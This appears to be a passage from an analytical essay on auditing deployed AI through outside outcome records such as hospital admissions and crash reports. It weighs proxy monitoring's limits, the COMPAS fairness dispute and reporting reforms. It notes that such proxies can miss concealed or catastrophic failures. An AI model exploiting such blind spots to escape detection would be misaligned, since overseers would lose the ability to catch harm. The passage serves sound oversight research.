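The argument for proxy monitoring is strongest where nobody knows what to look for. Bajaj classified 36 AI incidents from verifiable public sources and found that 53% were silent, meaning they came to light only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. Some of Bajaj's categories count as silent by definition, which inflates that share, but the list also omits silent failures that nobody discovered. Harm to people outside the company is one of the few ways these failures become visible, and police, hospitals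 and insurers already record much of it. Their records can also set an upper limit on harm. In the Danish example, if chatbots were causing hundreds of extra admissions a year in one region, somebody with a good comparison group should be able to detect them.

The argument against such measures is that people will treat an unchanged rate as proof of safety. In the earlier hospital example, an audit with 50,000 person-years per group could easily miss a tool that doubled admissions among the patients it influenced. A manager who sees "no significant change" may then cancel the case reviews that would have found the problem. Developers will also prefer to publish the measures on which they do well. A company that cuts injuries by 82% deserves credit, but that figure doesn't show that its cars drive safely in construction zones.

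For ordinary, frequent harms, the danger comes mainly from how people use the result, and auditors can reduce it. They should publish every reassuring finding with the smallest harm they could reliably have detected, and nobody should drop other checks because of such a finding. Waymo makes a similar distinction on its data page. It uses crash rates to check its earlier safety judgements, but uses a separate process to decide, before launch, whether each software release is safe enough. But the objection is right for catastrophic or concealed failures, because a good record on a proxy that could not have detected the failure is no evidence against it.

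### Outcome data in proposals for auditing deployed AI

Recent proposals give outcome data a small role. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) want auditors to monitor continuously whether a system breaks agreed limits, such as those on safety and fairness, and to estimate how uncertain their findings are. They acknowledge that the true outcome may become known late or never, and that effects on society often need long-term study. But their overview of who can audit what concentrates on training data, documentation, logs and the system's responses, and none of its examples uses records from police, hospitals or insurers.

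The dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts have used to predict reoffending, shows why auditors need to choose a criterion first. The news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS was unfair because it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The developer replied that it was fair because a given score meant the same risk for every group. Each side could be right by its own definition. An audit of a coding agent could reach the same deadlock if nobody decides in advance whether to measure bad changes as a share of all changes or as a number per week.

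Li and colleagues question the practice of deploying a system and waiting for outcomes, because it is expensive and the system may not be safe. Their method instead adds targeted trials to existing logs. They show mathematically that more logs from an old system cannot help predict how a new one will behave in situations the old one never entered. By the same reasoning, a comparison with human driving over 271 million miles on surface streets is little evidence of how a robotaxi handles a closed freeway lane. The method needs a score for the result of each trial, so someone still has to decide which outcomes matter and how to measure them.

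Teoh and colleagues make the most practical proposals. They had to reduce 1,692 federal crash records to 977 separate incidents and then read the descriptions themselves, an approach they call unsustainable as the number of robotaxis grows. They want operators to report mileage by month and location, and to separate driverless from supervised driving. They want the regulator to mark one main record for each crash, use the same injury scale as the police and stop companies from blacking out entire descriptions. None of these changes requires access to the software. The equivalent for a chatbot would be monthly user numbers by region and model version. For a coding agent, it would be a permanent label on every code change, identifying the agent, its version and the person who approved the change.
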